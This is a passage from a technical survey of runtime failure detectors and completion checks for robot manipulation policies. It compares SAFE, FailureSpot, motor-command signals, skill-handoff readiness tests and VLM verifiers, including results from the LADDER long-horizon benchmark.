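| 10% | 27% | 13% |
| 20% | 33% | 20% |

At the 10% target, adding contrast sets only to training or only to calibration lowered the rate to about 15%, so either step alone gave most of the benefit. The near-perfect detection of failures deserves some suspicion because, if the runs kept their original lengths, failing runs had more time to cross the threshold.

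The difference between a 27% and a 13% false-alarm rate can determine whether a check is worth having. If a skill succeeds 90% of the time, the fallback performs as assumed in the earlier break-even table, and every failure triggers an alarm early enough, either detector would rescue 50 failures per 1,000 runs. Plain SAFE would also turn about 72 successes into failures, for a net loss of 22 successes, while the version with contrast sets would turn about 35 into failures, for a net gain of 15.

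On the real arm running π0, the main problem was missed failures. At a target false-alarm rate of 10%, plain SAFE's F1 was only 0.17, which implies that it caught roughly one failure in ten. Adding contrast sets to training raised that to about three in ten, but adding them to calibration as well lowered it to about two in ten. This is probably because successful runs in odd conditions have higher scores, so including them in calibration raises the threshold and more failures go undetected. The same trade-off may explain why, for OpenVLA in simulation, using contrast sets for both steps lowered F1 from 0.84 to 0.77 at a 2% target, although it helped at less strict targets.

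Plain SAFE did better on π0-FAST, the real arm's other policy, with an F1 of 0.63 at the 10% target. Contrast sets raised the F1 to 0.77 when used only in training and to 0.69 when used in both steps.

These gains require more robot time, and someone has to arrange the scenes and label the outcomes. For the real arm, Rajaprakash and colleagues added about 60 contrast runs per policy to about 85 ordinary ones. In simulation, they added 177 contrast runs for π0 and 373 for OpenVLA to about 500 ordinary runs each. Training the detector in simulation and using real contrast runs only for calibration could reduce the work. For π0 on the real arm, this approach gave an average F1 of 0.52, compared with 0.48 for a detector trained and calibrated on real runs.

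Adding further variety, in the form of unusual lighting, table textures and sentence structures, generally gave worse results than using only extra objects and simple rewordings. The method also does not restore the formal guarantee, as Rajaprakash and colleagues acknowledge, and a change missing from the contrast sets can still make the threshold unreliable.

### The right verdict at the wrong moment

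Another problem is that SAFE labels whole training runs as successes or failures. If a robot carries a mug correctly for 20 seconds and then drops it, those 20 seconds are labeled "failure" too. The detector may learn to recognize runs that end badly without learning when they go wrong.

In *FailureSpot*, Ma, Liu and Zhu (2026) tested SAFE and other failure detectors on 500 LIBERO-10 runs for each of three policies. They marked, frame by frame, when the robot left its course and, in some cases, when it recovered. They measured how well each detector ranked failed runs above successful ones, and bad moments above good ones. For π0-FAST on familiar tasks, SAFE's LSTM version scored 0.83 on whole runs but only 0.66 on individual moments. Even when SAFE classifies a whole run correctly, an orchestrator using it could interrupt a sound grasp or react only after the robot has dropped a mug.

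FailureSpot, their own detector, reads the same internal features but needs a person to label each moment of a few runs, no more than about 22. It first trains on rough labels calculated from the planned movements, which mark a moment as suspicious if successive plans disagree or the movements are large. The researchers then select the runs about which the detector is least certain for the person to label. The table compares the running-total version of SAFE with the matching version of FailureSpot on new tasks.

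| Policy | SAFE, whole runs | FailureSpot, whole runs | SAFE, moments | FailureSpot, moments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.77 | 0.91 |
| π0-FAST | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| OpenVLA | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.63 |

Most of the improvement for π0 came from the human labels. With only the rough labels, the detector scored 0.34 on individual moments, worse than chance. The rough labels mark large movements as signs of trouble, but a stalled arm hardly moves. FailureSpot did not improve results on new tasks for OpenVLA, which often stalls.

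SAFE also scored lower here than in its own paper, where it reached 0.73 on new tasks with both OpenVLA and π0. Ma and colleagues trained on three tasks and held out seven, almost the reverse of the split in that paper, so the detector may need to train on a wide range of tasks to learn what failures have in common.

Park and colleagues tried to locate the start of a failure without labeling individual moments. They trained a detector so that its highest score in a failed run would exceed its highest score in a successful one. The training also finds the sharpest rise in each failed run's scores and pushes the scores after it above those before it. On new LIBERO-10 tasks with π0, the detector reached a balanced accuracy of 0.89, compared with 0.80 for SAFE, and on the new cube-handling tasks it reached 0.91, compared with 0.80. On OpenVLA's runs, it reached 0.84 and took about a millisecond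 per step, while a VLM judging the camera images reached 0.71 and took 2.3 seconds.

Like the FIPER experiments, the tests of SAFE and FailureSpot scored recorded runs and had no fallback.

### Monitoring motor commands alone

A company that buys a robot may not have access to the model's internal features, but it can usually read the commands sent to the motors. *How VLAs Fail Differently* (Gupta, 2026) examines what can be learned from these commands, using 450 simulated episodes and three types of policy. VQ-BeT picks movements from a learned set of discrete options, Diffusion Policy gradually turns random noise into a smooth movement, and ACT outputs continuous action chunks. Gupta calls them VLAs, but they are small policies trained for single tasks.

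The table shows how well three measurements ranked failed episodes above successful ones. Reversals are changes in the direction of a command, jerk measures how quickly acceleration changes, and velocity violations are commands that exceed a speed limit.

| Policy | Task | Reversals | Jerk | Velocity violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQ-BeT | Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.69 |
| Diffusion Policy | Pushing a T-shaped object | 0.79 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
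| ACT | Passing a cube between two arms | 0.91 | 0.69 | 0.52 |

Frequent reversals suggest that a policy is wavering between actions, and they predicted failure in all three cases. Jerk worked well only for VQ-BeT, whose movements jump between discrete options. Diffusion Policy's movements tended to stay smooth when it failed. Gupta calls velocity violations useless for prediction everywhere, but this is too strong for VQ-BeT, where they scored 0.69, which counts as moderately useful for jerk. Speed limits can still protect people and hardware even if they don't predict whether a task will succeed.

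The evidence is limited because the scores cover only some of the 450 episodes, 100 for each of the first two policies and 50 for ACT. ACT also performed a different task, so its results may reflect the task as much as the policy. Each measurement covers a whole episode, so the scores show whether failed runs look different afterwards, but not how early an alarm could have come.

Gupta did not test OpenVLA or π0, and the failures Ma and colleagues observed give reason for caution. π0 often repeated unsuccessful grasps, which might produce many reversals, but OpenVLA often stopped moving, which would produce few. Gupta's measure of stalling was no better than chance for any of the three policies. In the FailureSpot tests, an existing detector that learned from the size and consistency of planned movements scored 0.70 with π0 and 0.59 with OpenVLA on whole runs of new tasks. On individual moments,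 it scored 0.55 with π0 and 0.65 with OpenVLA.

Motor commands alone also cannot show that a smooth reach is for the wrong object. Gupta points out that detecting this error requires the camera image and the instruction as well. SAFE's features depend on both, but its training labels record only whether a run succeeded, and its published test results do not include a separate count of wrong-object failures.

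### What each signal needs

The choice of signal depends partly on what the operator can access and what runs are available.

| Signal | Needed during operation | Needed beforehand | With a different policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal features, as in SAFE | Access to the model's hidden layers | Successful and failed runs | The detector needs retraining |
| Camera images, as in ReAP's detector | Camera images | Successful and failed runs | The input stays the same, but the failures may look different |
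| Several sampled plans, as in FIPER | Repeated sampling from the policy | Successful runs | The policy must produce varied samples |
| Motor commands, as in Gupta's tests | Motor commands | Good runs to set limits | Reversals worked for three policies, jerk clearly for only one |

The detectors also differ in speed. In the tests by Liu and colleagues, π0.5 took 67 milliseconds to produce an action, and SAFE added almost no time. FIPER's repeated sampling raised the total to 225 milliseconds. The camera-based detector took 10 milliseconds and could run without waiting for the policy. Its balanced accuracy was higher than SAFE's for OpenVLA (0.74 against 0.69) but lower for π0 (0.84 against 0.87), so access to the model's internals did not always make a detector more accurate.

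Reversals have the best evidence of carrying over between policies. The same simple measurement worked for three policies, although an operator would still have to set a new limit for each. SAFE's training method carries over, but a trained SAFE detector works only with one model's features. In SimplerEnv, two copies of the same model needed separate detectors because each copy had learned to control a different robot.

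## Checking that one skill leaves the robot ready for the next: a household-robot study

The handoff problem occurs when one skill ends normally, without triggering any alarm, but leaves the robot in a state that is out of distribution for the next skill. Suppose the orchestrator runs a skill to walk to a can of soup, then another to pick it up. If the walk counts as finished once the can is in view, the robot may stop two metres away. The grasping skill then starts out of reach of the can, probably in a position that was not in its training data.

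In *Adversarial Skill Chaining for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation via Terminal State Regularization*, Lee, Lim and colleagues (2021) trained skills to end in states that suited the next one, and this worked on two furniture-assembly tasks. Earlier methods had trained each skill from a wider range of starting states, which becomes impractical as the sequence of skills grows. A runtime check instead leaves the skills unchanged and tests each handoff as it happens.

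### Skill contracts and the checking loop

A study published in July 2026 examined handoffs between skills in BEHAVIOR-1K, a simulated environment for household tasks. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge, these tasks combine reasoning, long-distance navigation and two-handed manipulation. Separate versions of π0.5 handled different groups of skills, such as grasping or opening and closing doors. The orchestrator called each skill through a contract with six parts.

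| Part of the contract | Example |
|---|---|
| Name | Move to |
| Arguments | The radio |
| Instruction for the policy | Navigate to the radio |
| Step budget | 800 steps, about 27 seconds |
| Checking interval | 200 steps, about 7 seconds |
| Postcondition | The radio is within arm's reach |

At each check, a VLM receives the current views from the head and wrist cameras and judges whether the postcondition holds. It returns a verdict, a confidence between 0 and 1, a reason and a suggestion for recovery. If the verdict is positive and the confidence exceeds 0.6, the orchestrator advances to the next skill. Otherwise, the skill continues or the orchestrator replans, which can mean trying the same skill again. An uncertain verdict never ends a skill.

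The step budget is also a check, and it can cause false rejections. Moving to an object took an average of 692 steps in the human demonstrations, so a robot that is 16% slower runs out of steps. The budget for opening a door is more generous, at 1,500 steps compared with an average of 941.

Based on the logs, the VLM seems to have answered less often than the interval implies. In one round of ten tasks, the system made 196 queries in 137,823 steps, or about one every 700.

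### Clean and chained starts

The researchers tested the skills in two ways. In the first, each skill started from a clean state taken from the boundary between two skills in a demonstration, and people reviewed the verdicts. Grasping succeeded in 28 of 29 attempts, moving to an object in 27 of 35, and closing a door in 4 of 6.

In the second, the robot attempted whole tasks, so each skill started wherever the previous one had ended. Mean progress was only 19.5% over ten tasks with three starting set-ups each. In the round described above, the verifier passed 100 of 232 skill attempts, and the robot completed one task.

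These results do not show how much of the loss occurred at handoffs. The clean test measured how many skills succeeded, while the chained test measured progress on a task. A long task can also fail often even if every handoff is perfect, because the skills' success rates multiply.

*Cracking Mobile Manipulation* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) estimated this effect in a different simulated kitchen. A VLA succeeded in 80% of single-skill tasks. If each skill in a longer task succeeded at that rate, average success on 20 longer tasks would be 41%, but the robot completed only 19%. Handoffs account for only part of that gap. The researchers attributed 26% of the 81 failed runs to navigation or a poor standing position, 21% to planning and 53% to manipulation.

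The household study also did not test a version of its system without retrying or replanning, so it cannot show how much recovery contributed. *Toward the Era of Agentic Embodied Intelligence* (2026) made a similar comparison on the 100 tasks of the 2026 BEHAVIOR challenge. Its system pauses when something goes wrong, diagnoses the problem and adjusts the policy's next movements. It completed 45.4% of runs, and the policies alone completed 40.6%. Most of its success therefore came from better policies, and the household study's low scores are a poor guide to what robots can now do in this environment.

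### A stricter test of arrival

The researchers ran the ten tasks with each of two postconditions for moving. The first required the robot to reach the area around the target, and the second required the target to be within arm's reach. The table compares one round with each postcondition, with a single set-up per task.

| | Reached the area | Within arm's reach |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts to move to an object | 74 | 99 |
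| Failures because the robot was not ready for the next skill | 23 | 35 |
| Failures to find or identify the target | 31 | 37 |
| Failures to carry out the action | 61 | 58 |
| Tasks completed | 0 | 1 |

The completed task was turning on a radio. At the first check, the VLM found no radio close up in the head camera's view and judged, with a confidence of 0.8, that the robot had not arrived. The orchestrator sent the robot to look for the radio again, and the robot switched it on once the radio was within reach.

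With the stricter test, the verifier identified 12 more readiness failures, and the robot made 25 more attempts to move closer. Some of the increase in failures comes from the definition, since some arrivals that used to pass now count as failures. Execution remained the largest cause, accounting for 58 of the 130 attributed failures. In 31 of those, the robot reached the object but did not get a firm grip, a problem that a better handoff does not correct.

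One extra success in ten runs could be chance, and the study does not report how many of the 25 extra moves were unnecessary. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence that a reach check helps. Their robot measures the distance to the target with a depth camera. It starts the manipulation if the target is within 0.75 m, shifts its base by at most 25 cm if the target is between 0.75 and 1 m away, and plans a path to a new standing position if the target is farther. They took both limits from successful training runs.

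Removing the check lowered success from 47% to 36% in 100 matched runs. Fourteen runs succeeded only with the check, and three succeeded only without it. Those three may include false rejections, where the robot moved away from a position that would have worked, but chance could also explain them.

The household study had no such distance measurement. Its VLM judged whether the target was within reach by how prominent it looked in the head camera. This is a rough guide, because a refrigerator can fill the view from a distance at which a can looks small.

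### What the audit covered

Two of the study's researchers audited a sample of the verifier's decisions. They looked at the same camera views without knowing the verdicts and agreed on 90% of the cases they could judge. They reached a shared judgement on 21 failure verdicts and confirmed 20 of them.

The paper concludes that the verifier almost never rejected a skill that had succeeded, but the audit does not establish this. It measured the share of failure verdicts that were wrong, while the false-rejection rate is the share of successful skills that the verifier rejected. Suppose a verifier issued 100 failure verdicts and five were wrong. If it accepted another 95 successful skills, its false-rejection rate is 5%, but if it accepted only 15, the rate is 25%. The sample is also small, with one error in 21 failure verdicts, so the true share of wrong verdicts could be as high as about 24%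 (95% confidence interval).

The audit gives no accuracy figure for success verdicts, so the rate of missed failures is unknown. Missed failures matter most at a handoff, because after a wrong success verdict the robot starts the next skill with an empty gripper or a closed door in front of it.

In the logs for the task of bringing in firewood, 15 of 16 skill attempts passed, but the task score was 0. According to the BEHAVIOR Challenge's *Challenge Leaderboard*, the score includes partial credit for each completed part of the goal, so a 0 after so many apparent successes is odd. Either some attempts were wrongly marked as passed or the orchestrator chose skills that did not advance the task.

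The audit also checked only whether a skill had failed, not why. The counts of readiness, search and execution failures come from the verifier's unaudited explanations.

### Choosing the test by the next skill

Requiring arm's reach after every move is a crude rule. If the robot is only passing through a doorway on its way to another room, it has no need to stop within reach of the door frame. The researchers therefore propose a readiness test that depends on the next skill. The orchestrator would advance only if

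φₜ ∧ ρ(sₜ, sₜ₊₁)

holds. Here φₜ is the current skill's own postcondition, ρ is the readiness test for the next skill, sₜ₊₁, and ∧ means that both must be true.

| Next skill | Readiness test |
|---|---|
| Pick up an object | The object is visible and close enough to grasp |
| Open a door | The handle or edge is visible and within reach |
| Close a door | The door is open, and its handle or edge is visible and within reach |
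| Press a button or turn on a switch | The control is visible and within reach |
| Put an object in a container | The robot is holding the object, the container is within reach and its opening looks usable |
| Put an object on a surface | The robot is holding the object and the surface is within reach |
| Move to an object | No further condition |

Each type of skill needs one template, whichever skill came before it, so the study's nine skills need nine templates instead of 81 rules, one for each ordered pair of skills. The test covers only the next skill, while STAP estimates success over a whole sequence, but the test uses images of the state the robot has actually reached.

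The researchers have not tested this proposal. One difficulty is that what counts as "within reach" may depend on the policy. In *Learning to Move from and for Manipulation Policies*, Zheng, Cao and Liu (2026) ran four policies from the same 100 positions around a simulated refrigerator, and each policy succeeded from a different set of them.

Their alternative uses the manipulation policy itself to learn when the robot is ready to start. They recorded where the policy succeeded and trained a predictor to estimate, from the robot's current view, how likely the policy is to succeed from nearby positions. A controller compares the value of starting the manipulation now with the value of moving further, taking the extra travel into account. It hands control to the manipulation policy when moving no longer seems worthwhile.

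Across eight tasks in kitchens that were absent from training, this method raised success from 19.2% to 47.0%. It succeeded 82.2% of the time at closing a refrigerator, 30.5 percentage points more than stopping at a fixed distance that had generally worked well. The method requires additional training because each task and policy needs its own predictor. The tests covered only simulated kitchens and starting distances of up to 2.5 m.

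### Obstacles left by the previous skill

The proposed templates also do not check whether anything blocks the arm. Zhang, Xiang and Chen (2026) show why this matters in *VLAs Execute, Code Recovers*. They tested π0.5 on 640 simulated handoffs between two skills. The second skill succeeded 98.0% of the time on its own, but only 14.2% when it ran directly after the first. Returning the arm to its usual starting position raised this to 82.8%.

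Collisions caused much of the remaining drop in success. After opening a drawer, the robot failed all ten attempts to push a plate because its arm hit the drawer. Across the 640 handoffs, erasing leftover objects from the camera images barely helped, while physically resetting the objects raised success to 92.8%. The policy repeated its practised movement whether or not it could see the obstacle.

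Zhang and colleagues use this repetition to predict collisions. They run each skill alone, keep between 37 and 89 successful runs, and divide the workspace into 1 cm cells. For each cell x, they calculate

E(x) = number of runs in which the arm or its load passed through x / total number of runs

Before a skill starts, the check examines every object that earlier skills have moved or opened. It reports an obstacle if any part of such an object is in a cell where E(x), the fraction of runs in which the arm passed through that cell, is at least 0.05. For example, if the arm passed through a cell in 30 of 60 runs, E(x) is 0.5, and an open drawer in that cell blocks the skill.

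A version of this check that also estimated the chance of success scored 0.902 on the ranking scale, compared with 0.793 for the best VLM. After the middle drawer was opened, one VLM judged nearly every possible next skill to be blocked, including turning on the stove, which succeeded in all ten trials. The geometric check also sometimes rejects skills that would work. Of the six skills it flagged after the same drawer was opened, one still succeeded at least half the time despite the contact.

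When the check finds an open drawer, a scripted routine closes it before the next skill starts. After the middle drawer had been opened, this routine raised the success rate from 38.9% to 95.6%. The rate was 84.4% when the routine ran only after the arm had touched something. If the user wanted the drawer open, the robot has to open it again at the end.

In *Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams*, Wagh, Fang and colleagues (2026) tested a fallback for robots that have already stalled. They selected ten three-skill sequences on which the original policies did especially badly. The individual skills succeeded 79% of the time on average from clean starts, but the full sequences succeeded only 7.6% of the time, even though the arm returned to its starting position between skills.

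The study's monitor raises an alarm when a skill stops making progress. A learned policy then tries to restore the scene, for example by closing a drawer, and the original skill resumes. With some extra training for the resumed skills, this recovery method raised success to 26.5%. Returning the arm to its starting position and retrying gave 12.9%, while a perfect reset in the simulator gave 51.8%.

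Sampling more attempts from the same policy did not help in these stalled states, where all eight attempts failed. From clean starts, choosing the best of eight attempts raised success from 35% to 100%.

Wagh and colleagues' monitor caught 95% of stalls and raised false alarms in 7% of cases. A false alarm could do more harm here than an unnecessary retry, because the fallback changes the scene. Closing a drawer helps if the drawer is blocking the arm, but ruins the next step if the robot is about to put a bowl inside.

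## Checking completion and retrying in long tasks: the LADDER benchmark

A robot that has to put away ten objects must judge at least ten times whether a subgoal is finished. Missing a failure leaves an object out of place, and rejecting a success uses up time needed for the remaining objects. *LADDER*, a benchmark published in October 2026, provides evidence on how much these errors matter as tasks get longer. It contains 145 simulated tasks with 1 to 10 subgoals, and each system attempts them in 2,024 episodes.

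Every subgoal is a single pick-and-place action. Most tasks belong to a series in which each longer task adds subgoals to those of the shorter one, such as "put the carrot on the plate" and then "put the carrot and the spoon on the plate". An episode succeeds only if the robot completes every subgoal and follows any rules about order or about objects to leave alone.

The tasks form three suites. SimplerEnv-Long and RobotArena-∞-Long use a small WidowX arm with a policy similar to π0, and RoboLab-Long uses a Franka arm with π0.5. The robot has 20 seconds per subgoal in the first two suites and 60 to 330 seconds per task in RoboLab-Long. The clock stops while a model is computing, so a slow verifier does not use up the robot's time.

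### The same policy with and without a check

To measure the value of a check, the researchers compared two systems with the same policy and planning method. In both, the VLM Gemini 3.7 Flash splits the instruction into subgoals at the start. The policy does not signal when it has finished, so the orchestrator monitors the gripper and assumes an attempt has ended when the gripper opens after staying closed for a moment. The unchecked system then moves on to the next subgoal, whether or not the attempt succeeded. The checked system sends the current camera image to Gemini and moves on if Gemini judges the subgoal complete. Otherwise, it gives the policy the same subgoal again.

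Gemini is prompted to count the objects of the right kind at the destination, excluding any still in the gripper. For a deep container, it has to work by elimination, counting a lemon as in the bin if it is neither elsewhere in the scene nor in the gripper. A lemon that has rolled off the table might therefore be counted as in the bin.

A third system, used as a reference, takes the correct subgoals from the simulator and checks the simulator's true state to decide when each one is finished, so it makes no errors in planning or in judging completion.

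| Suite | Episodes | Success without the check | Success with the check | Success with the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimplerEnv-Long | 1,296 | 21.5% | 25.2% | 29.5% |
| RobotArena-∞-Long | 376 | 16.2% | 24.2% | 25.5% |
| RoboLab-Long | 352 | 28.1% | 25.6% | 34.4% |
| All | 2,024 | 21.7% | 25.0% | 29.6% |

In a task-by-task comparison, the check raised the success rate by 3.4 percentage points overall (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 5.3). In RoboLab-Long, success was lower with the check, but the difference could easily be chance because the intervals overlap so much (roughly 23% to 33% without the check and 21% to 30% with it).

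Differences in how the two systems restart and wait also complicate the comparison. In RoboLab-Long, the unchecked system starts its plan again after the last subgoal, so it can retry subgoals without detecting which ones need it. In the other two suites it doesn't restart, and it can wait indefinitely for the gripper to open, whereas the checked system queries Gemini after nine seconds without a release. These differences probably favour the unchecked system in RoboLab-Long and the checked one in the other two suites.

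Combining the suites by task length gives the following success rates.

| Subgoals | Episodes | Policy given the whole instruction | Without the check | With the check | With the true state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 85% | 81% | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 368 | 27% | 55% | 58% | 65% |
| 3 | 336 | 7% | 29% | 36% | 43% |
| 4 | 256 | 4% | 14% | 20% | 26% |
| 5 | 216 | 0% | 7% | 8% | 11% |
| 6 to 10 | 752 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 7% |

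Most of the improvement on two-subgoal tasks comes from splitting up the instruction, which doubles the success rate even without a check. The check helps most on tasks with three or four subgoals.

On single-subgoal tasks, the policy alone succeeded in 82 of 96 episodes (85.4%) and the checked system in 77 (80.2%). The true-state reference, which makes no verification mistakes, also succeeded in 77, and the unchecked system in 78, so the verifier's mistakes do not explain the gap. The simulator ends an episode as soon as the task succeeds, so a false rejection is unlikely to make a one-step task fail. The five-episode difference could be due to chance or to something the checked, unchecked and reference systems share, such as the wording of the subgoal.

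### Fewer abandoned subgoals, more that the robot never reached

The check did prevent the robot from moving on too early. Averaged over the suites, the unchecked system lost 32.6% of all subgoals because it moved on before finishing them and never completed them later. A simpler version that moved on at fixed intervals lost 43.4%. With the check, the system lost 3.4%.

But the share of subgoals left incomplete for any reason barely changed, falling from about 55% to 53%. The checked system kept retrying difficult subgoals and often ran out of time before reaching later ones. It never reached 21.8% of subgoals, compared with 5.7% for the unchecked system. If the first of five objects is hard to grasp, the unchecked robot fails the task by leaving it behind, though it may place the other four. The checked robot may spend the whole episode on the first object and also fail.

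### How often the verifier was wrong

The researchers compared Gemini's verdicts with the simulator's true state in 23,145 calls. Gemini's "done" verdicts were correct 88.6% of the time (precision), so about one in nine was a missed failure. When a subgoal was finished, Gemini returned "done" in 61.8% of checks (recall) and wrongly judged it unfinished in the rest.

The share of finished subgoals that went through an unnecessary retry may differ from 38%, because one difficult image can produce several wrong verdicts in a row. Suppose a robot finishes ten subgoals. Eight pass at the first check, and the other two each fail three checks before passing. Recall is then ten passes out of 16 checks, or 62.5%, although the verifier wrongly rejected only two of the ten subgoals.

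After a false rejection, the orchestrator tells the policy to put the carrot on the plate when the carrot is already there. The robot could pick the carrot up again and drop it elsewhere, but this happened in at most 0.1% of subgoals in any suite. The main harm was lost time. In RobotArena-∞-Long, 4.4% of subgoals were lost because the orchestrator was still repeating a finished subgoal when the episode ended. In the other suites, the figure was between 1% and 2%. In terms of the earlier break-even formula, false rejections were frequent, but each one usually did little harm.

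A missed failure is harder to correct because the orchestrator removes the subgoal from its list and does not return to it. Gemini's wrong "done" verdicts left between 2% and 5% of subgoals unfinished, depending on the suite.

### Trading one error for the other

The researchers also gave ten models still images from recorded runs and asked whether particular subgoals were complete. The table shows seven of them.

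| Model | Finished subgoals judged unfinished | Unfinished subgoals judged finished |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27% | 14% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 29% | 14% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 12% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 41% | 3% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 2 | 46% | 2% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 32% | 66% |

The models that wrongly rejected fewer finished subgoals missed more failures, except for the smallest model, which is poor at recognizing unfinished work. The Gemini models were less likely to declare success, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Qwen3.8-27B accepted more subgoals, both finished and unfinished.

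The chance of missing a failure grows with each retry, as it did with each extra candidate in SEAL. If a robot fails three times at the same subgoal and the verifier's errors are independent, a verifier with GPT-5.6 Sol's miss rate would accept at least one of the failures 36% of the time, compared with 10% for Gemini 3.7 Flash's rate. A cautious verifier therefore suits an orchestrator that cannot return to a subgoal, provided there is time for unnecessary retries.

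The still-image test is only a rough guide to performance during a task. Gemini 3.7 Flash recognized 81% of finished subgoals in the RoboLab-Long images, but its recall was 63% while the robot was running in that suite.

Other systems are also cautious about declaring a task complete. *MobiAgent* (2026) prompts its critic to require positive evidence of completion and to treat unclear cases as incomplete. *Make Your VLA More Robust Without More Data By Interleaving Motion Planning* (2026) warns that a false report of completion can cause a chain of later failures. Its checker judges a state visible in one image, such as whether a can is in the bin, because one image cannot show whether the robot put it there. If the checker doesn't confirm completion, the policy continues until a time limit.

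A verifier can also let the operator choose the balance between the two errors. *RoboJev* (2026) describes a video judge that outputs a calibrated probability of success. An operator could require a probability of 95% before a robot closes a cupboard on a stack of plates, but accept 60% for tidying toys.

### What a perfect check would add

The true-state reference, which had correct subgoals and perfect verdicts, succeeded in 29.6% of episodes, 4.5 points more than the system with Gemini's check (95% interval 2.6 to 6.6). Gemini's mistakes therefore explain only a small part of the failures. Most failures came from the policy, which often moved aimlessly without reaching the object.

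More time would probably not have helped much, because the checked system completed 42.1% of all subgoals in the first half of the permitted time and only another 7.4% in the second half. The π0.5 policy also tended to pick up objects it had already placed. In RoboLab-Long, even the true-state reference lost about 5% of its subgoals this way.

The reference shows the effect of perfect verdicts under particular retry rules, so a different fallback might do better. In the two WidowX suites, it retried a subgoal until time ran out, and it never reached 22% of the subgoals in one suite and 43% in the other. In RoboLab-Long, it set a difficult subgoal aside after 40 seconds, unless the order mattered, and returned to it later. It left only 8% of the subgoals unreached there, but set aside another 12% that it never completed. Setting a subgoal aside leaves time to try the others, but the policy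 still has to be able to do them.

### Retrying or replanning

Repeating a subgoal makes sense if the last attempt failed by bad luck, such as a slightly misplaced grasp, but less sense if the next attempt will fail for the same reason. *Goal2Skill* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that holds a drink can under a scanner with the barcode facing the wrong way. The grasp is fine, so the robot needs to keep hold of the can and add a step that rotates it.

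The system diagnoses a failure and then repeats the subgoal, adjusts the subgoal's instruction or settings, or rewrites the rest of the plan. It attempts each subgoal at most three times. On two simulated tasks that require memory of earlier steps, it succeeded 28.0% of the time on average. A version that detected failures but could only repeat the subgoal succeeded 17.5% of the time.

Goal2Skill also checks the whole goal after the last planned step, so it can catch failures it missed earlier. In one run, the robot had to uncover two hidden cubes, and the system had recorded both as uncovered when one was still hidden. Because the task was still incomplete at the end, the system reopened the mistaken step, and the robot completed it.

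Replanning brought no clear advantage in the LADDER tests. They included a system from *VoLo* (Chen, Hadfield and colleagues, 2026), which checks progress at regular intervals and can rewrite the remaining plan up to three times. It succeeded in 25.3% of episodes, compared with 25.0% for checking and retrying. It also made about twice as many VLM calls and lost more subgoals by moving on too early (12% against 3.4%). The two systems differ in when and how they check, so the result does not isolate the effect of replanning. The difference is probably small because a new plan still sends its subgoals to the same policy.

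In VoLo's own benchmark, the VLM could interrupt the policy and use separate grasping and placing routines, or resume the policy if the interruption turned out to be a false alarm. With these extra tools, VoLo succeeded in 41.8% of simulated runs, compared with 35.0% when the policy was its only tool and 12.6% for the policy without an orchestrator. The gain from the extra tools narrowly missed statistical significance. Chen and colleagues also examined the mistakes of four VLMs in this system and found that more than two-thirds were wrong judgements about completion, while planning errors were rare.

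The value of a check also depends on whether the orchestrator can return to an unfinished subgoal. In *What Matters in Orchestrating Robot Policies*, Hu, Shridhar and colleagues (2026) tested systems in which a VLM chooses the next instruction from the current scene each time the policy stops. Stopping the policy when a detector reported success worked more consistently than stopping it after a fixed time or a time predicted by the VLM. The detector had access to the simulator's state, and it kept its advantage when the researchers added moderate errors, but not large ones.

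A timer of 4 to 8 seconds was still workable in those tests. If such a system stops a skill too early, the VLM can detect that the carrot is not on the plate and call the skill again. LADDER's fixed plans mostly don't allow retries, so the same early stop makes the subgoal fail.

### Programmed movements and real robots

The two best systems in the benchmark move the arm with motion primitives instead of a learned policy. These are programmed movements, such as moving the gripper to a chosen point or closing it. GPT-Policy, which uses GPT-6 Astra to choose each primitive based on the latest image, succeeded in 62.0% of episodes. On tasks with ten subgoals, it succeeded about 39% of the time, compared with 3% for the learned policy with Gemini's check.

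PSP-Agent, which the LADDER researchers built, succeeded in 40.1% of episodes with the same VLM as the checked system. It checks a grasp by measuring whether the object has left its original position or how far the gripper has closed. After two failed movements, it sets the subgoal aside, tries the others, and then makes a new plan from the current image. PSP-Agent wrongly treated 16.2% of subgoals as complete and never finished them, yet it beat the true-state reference by 10.5 points because its more capable movements outweighed its less accurate judgments of completion.

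The simulator gave both systems exact depth measurements, which a real robot would not have. GPT-Policy's model fees averaged $4.02 per episode, compared with 13 cents for PSP-Agent and 4.5 cents for the checked system. GPT-Policy also made 40 to 70 model calls per episode, which took no simulated time, but a real robot would have to wait for them.

The researchers then tested three of the systems on real arms, estimating depth from ordinary camera images. The episode counts are per system.

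| Robot and task length | Episodes | Policy given the whole instruction | With subgoals and the check | PSP-Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WidowX, 1 subgoal | 24 | 66.7% | 75.0% | 100.0% |
| WidowX, 2 to 3 subgoals | 84 | 1.2% | 31.0% | 76.2% |
| Franka, 2 to 5 subgoals | 36 | 5.6% | 58.3% | 75.0% |

The three systems ranked in the same order as in simulation. The trials did not include the unchecked system, so they show the combined benefit of subgoals, checking and retrying. PSP-Agent was tested a month later than the others and was allowed nearly twice as many steps on one of the three Franka tasks. All its successes on that task took more steps than the other systems were allowed, so its lead on the Franka is partly due to the extra steps.

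### Scoring the skill separately from the task

Fallbacks also make it harder to tell whether a skill has improved. Suppose an old grasping policy succeeds 70% of the time, and a scripted grasp rescues 90% of its failures. The robot ends up holding the object 97% of the time. If a new policy succeeds only 40% of the time, the same fallback still brings the total to 94%, so a 30-point drop in the skill's success rate lowers the task's success rate by only 3 points.

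Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolving Robot Orchestrators and Policies through Deployment*, had to deal with this problem in Robo-COP, a system that retrains its policy on skills from its own runs. The orchestrator tries each new version of the policy during ordinary work, for up to 25 episodes in simulation, and falls back on the old version or scripted movements when it fails. Before adopting the new version, Robo-COP applies two numerical tests:

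new task success rate ≥ old task success rate − 0.1

new finish rate for skill s ≥ old finish rate for skill s − 0.1

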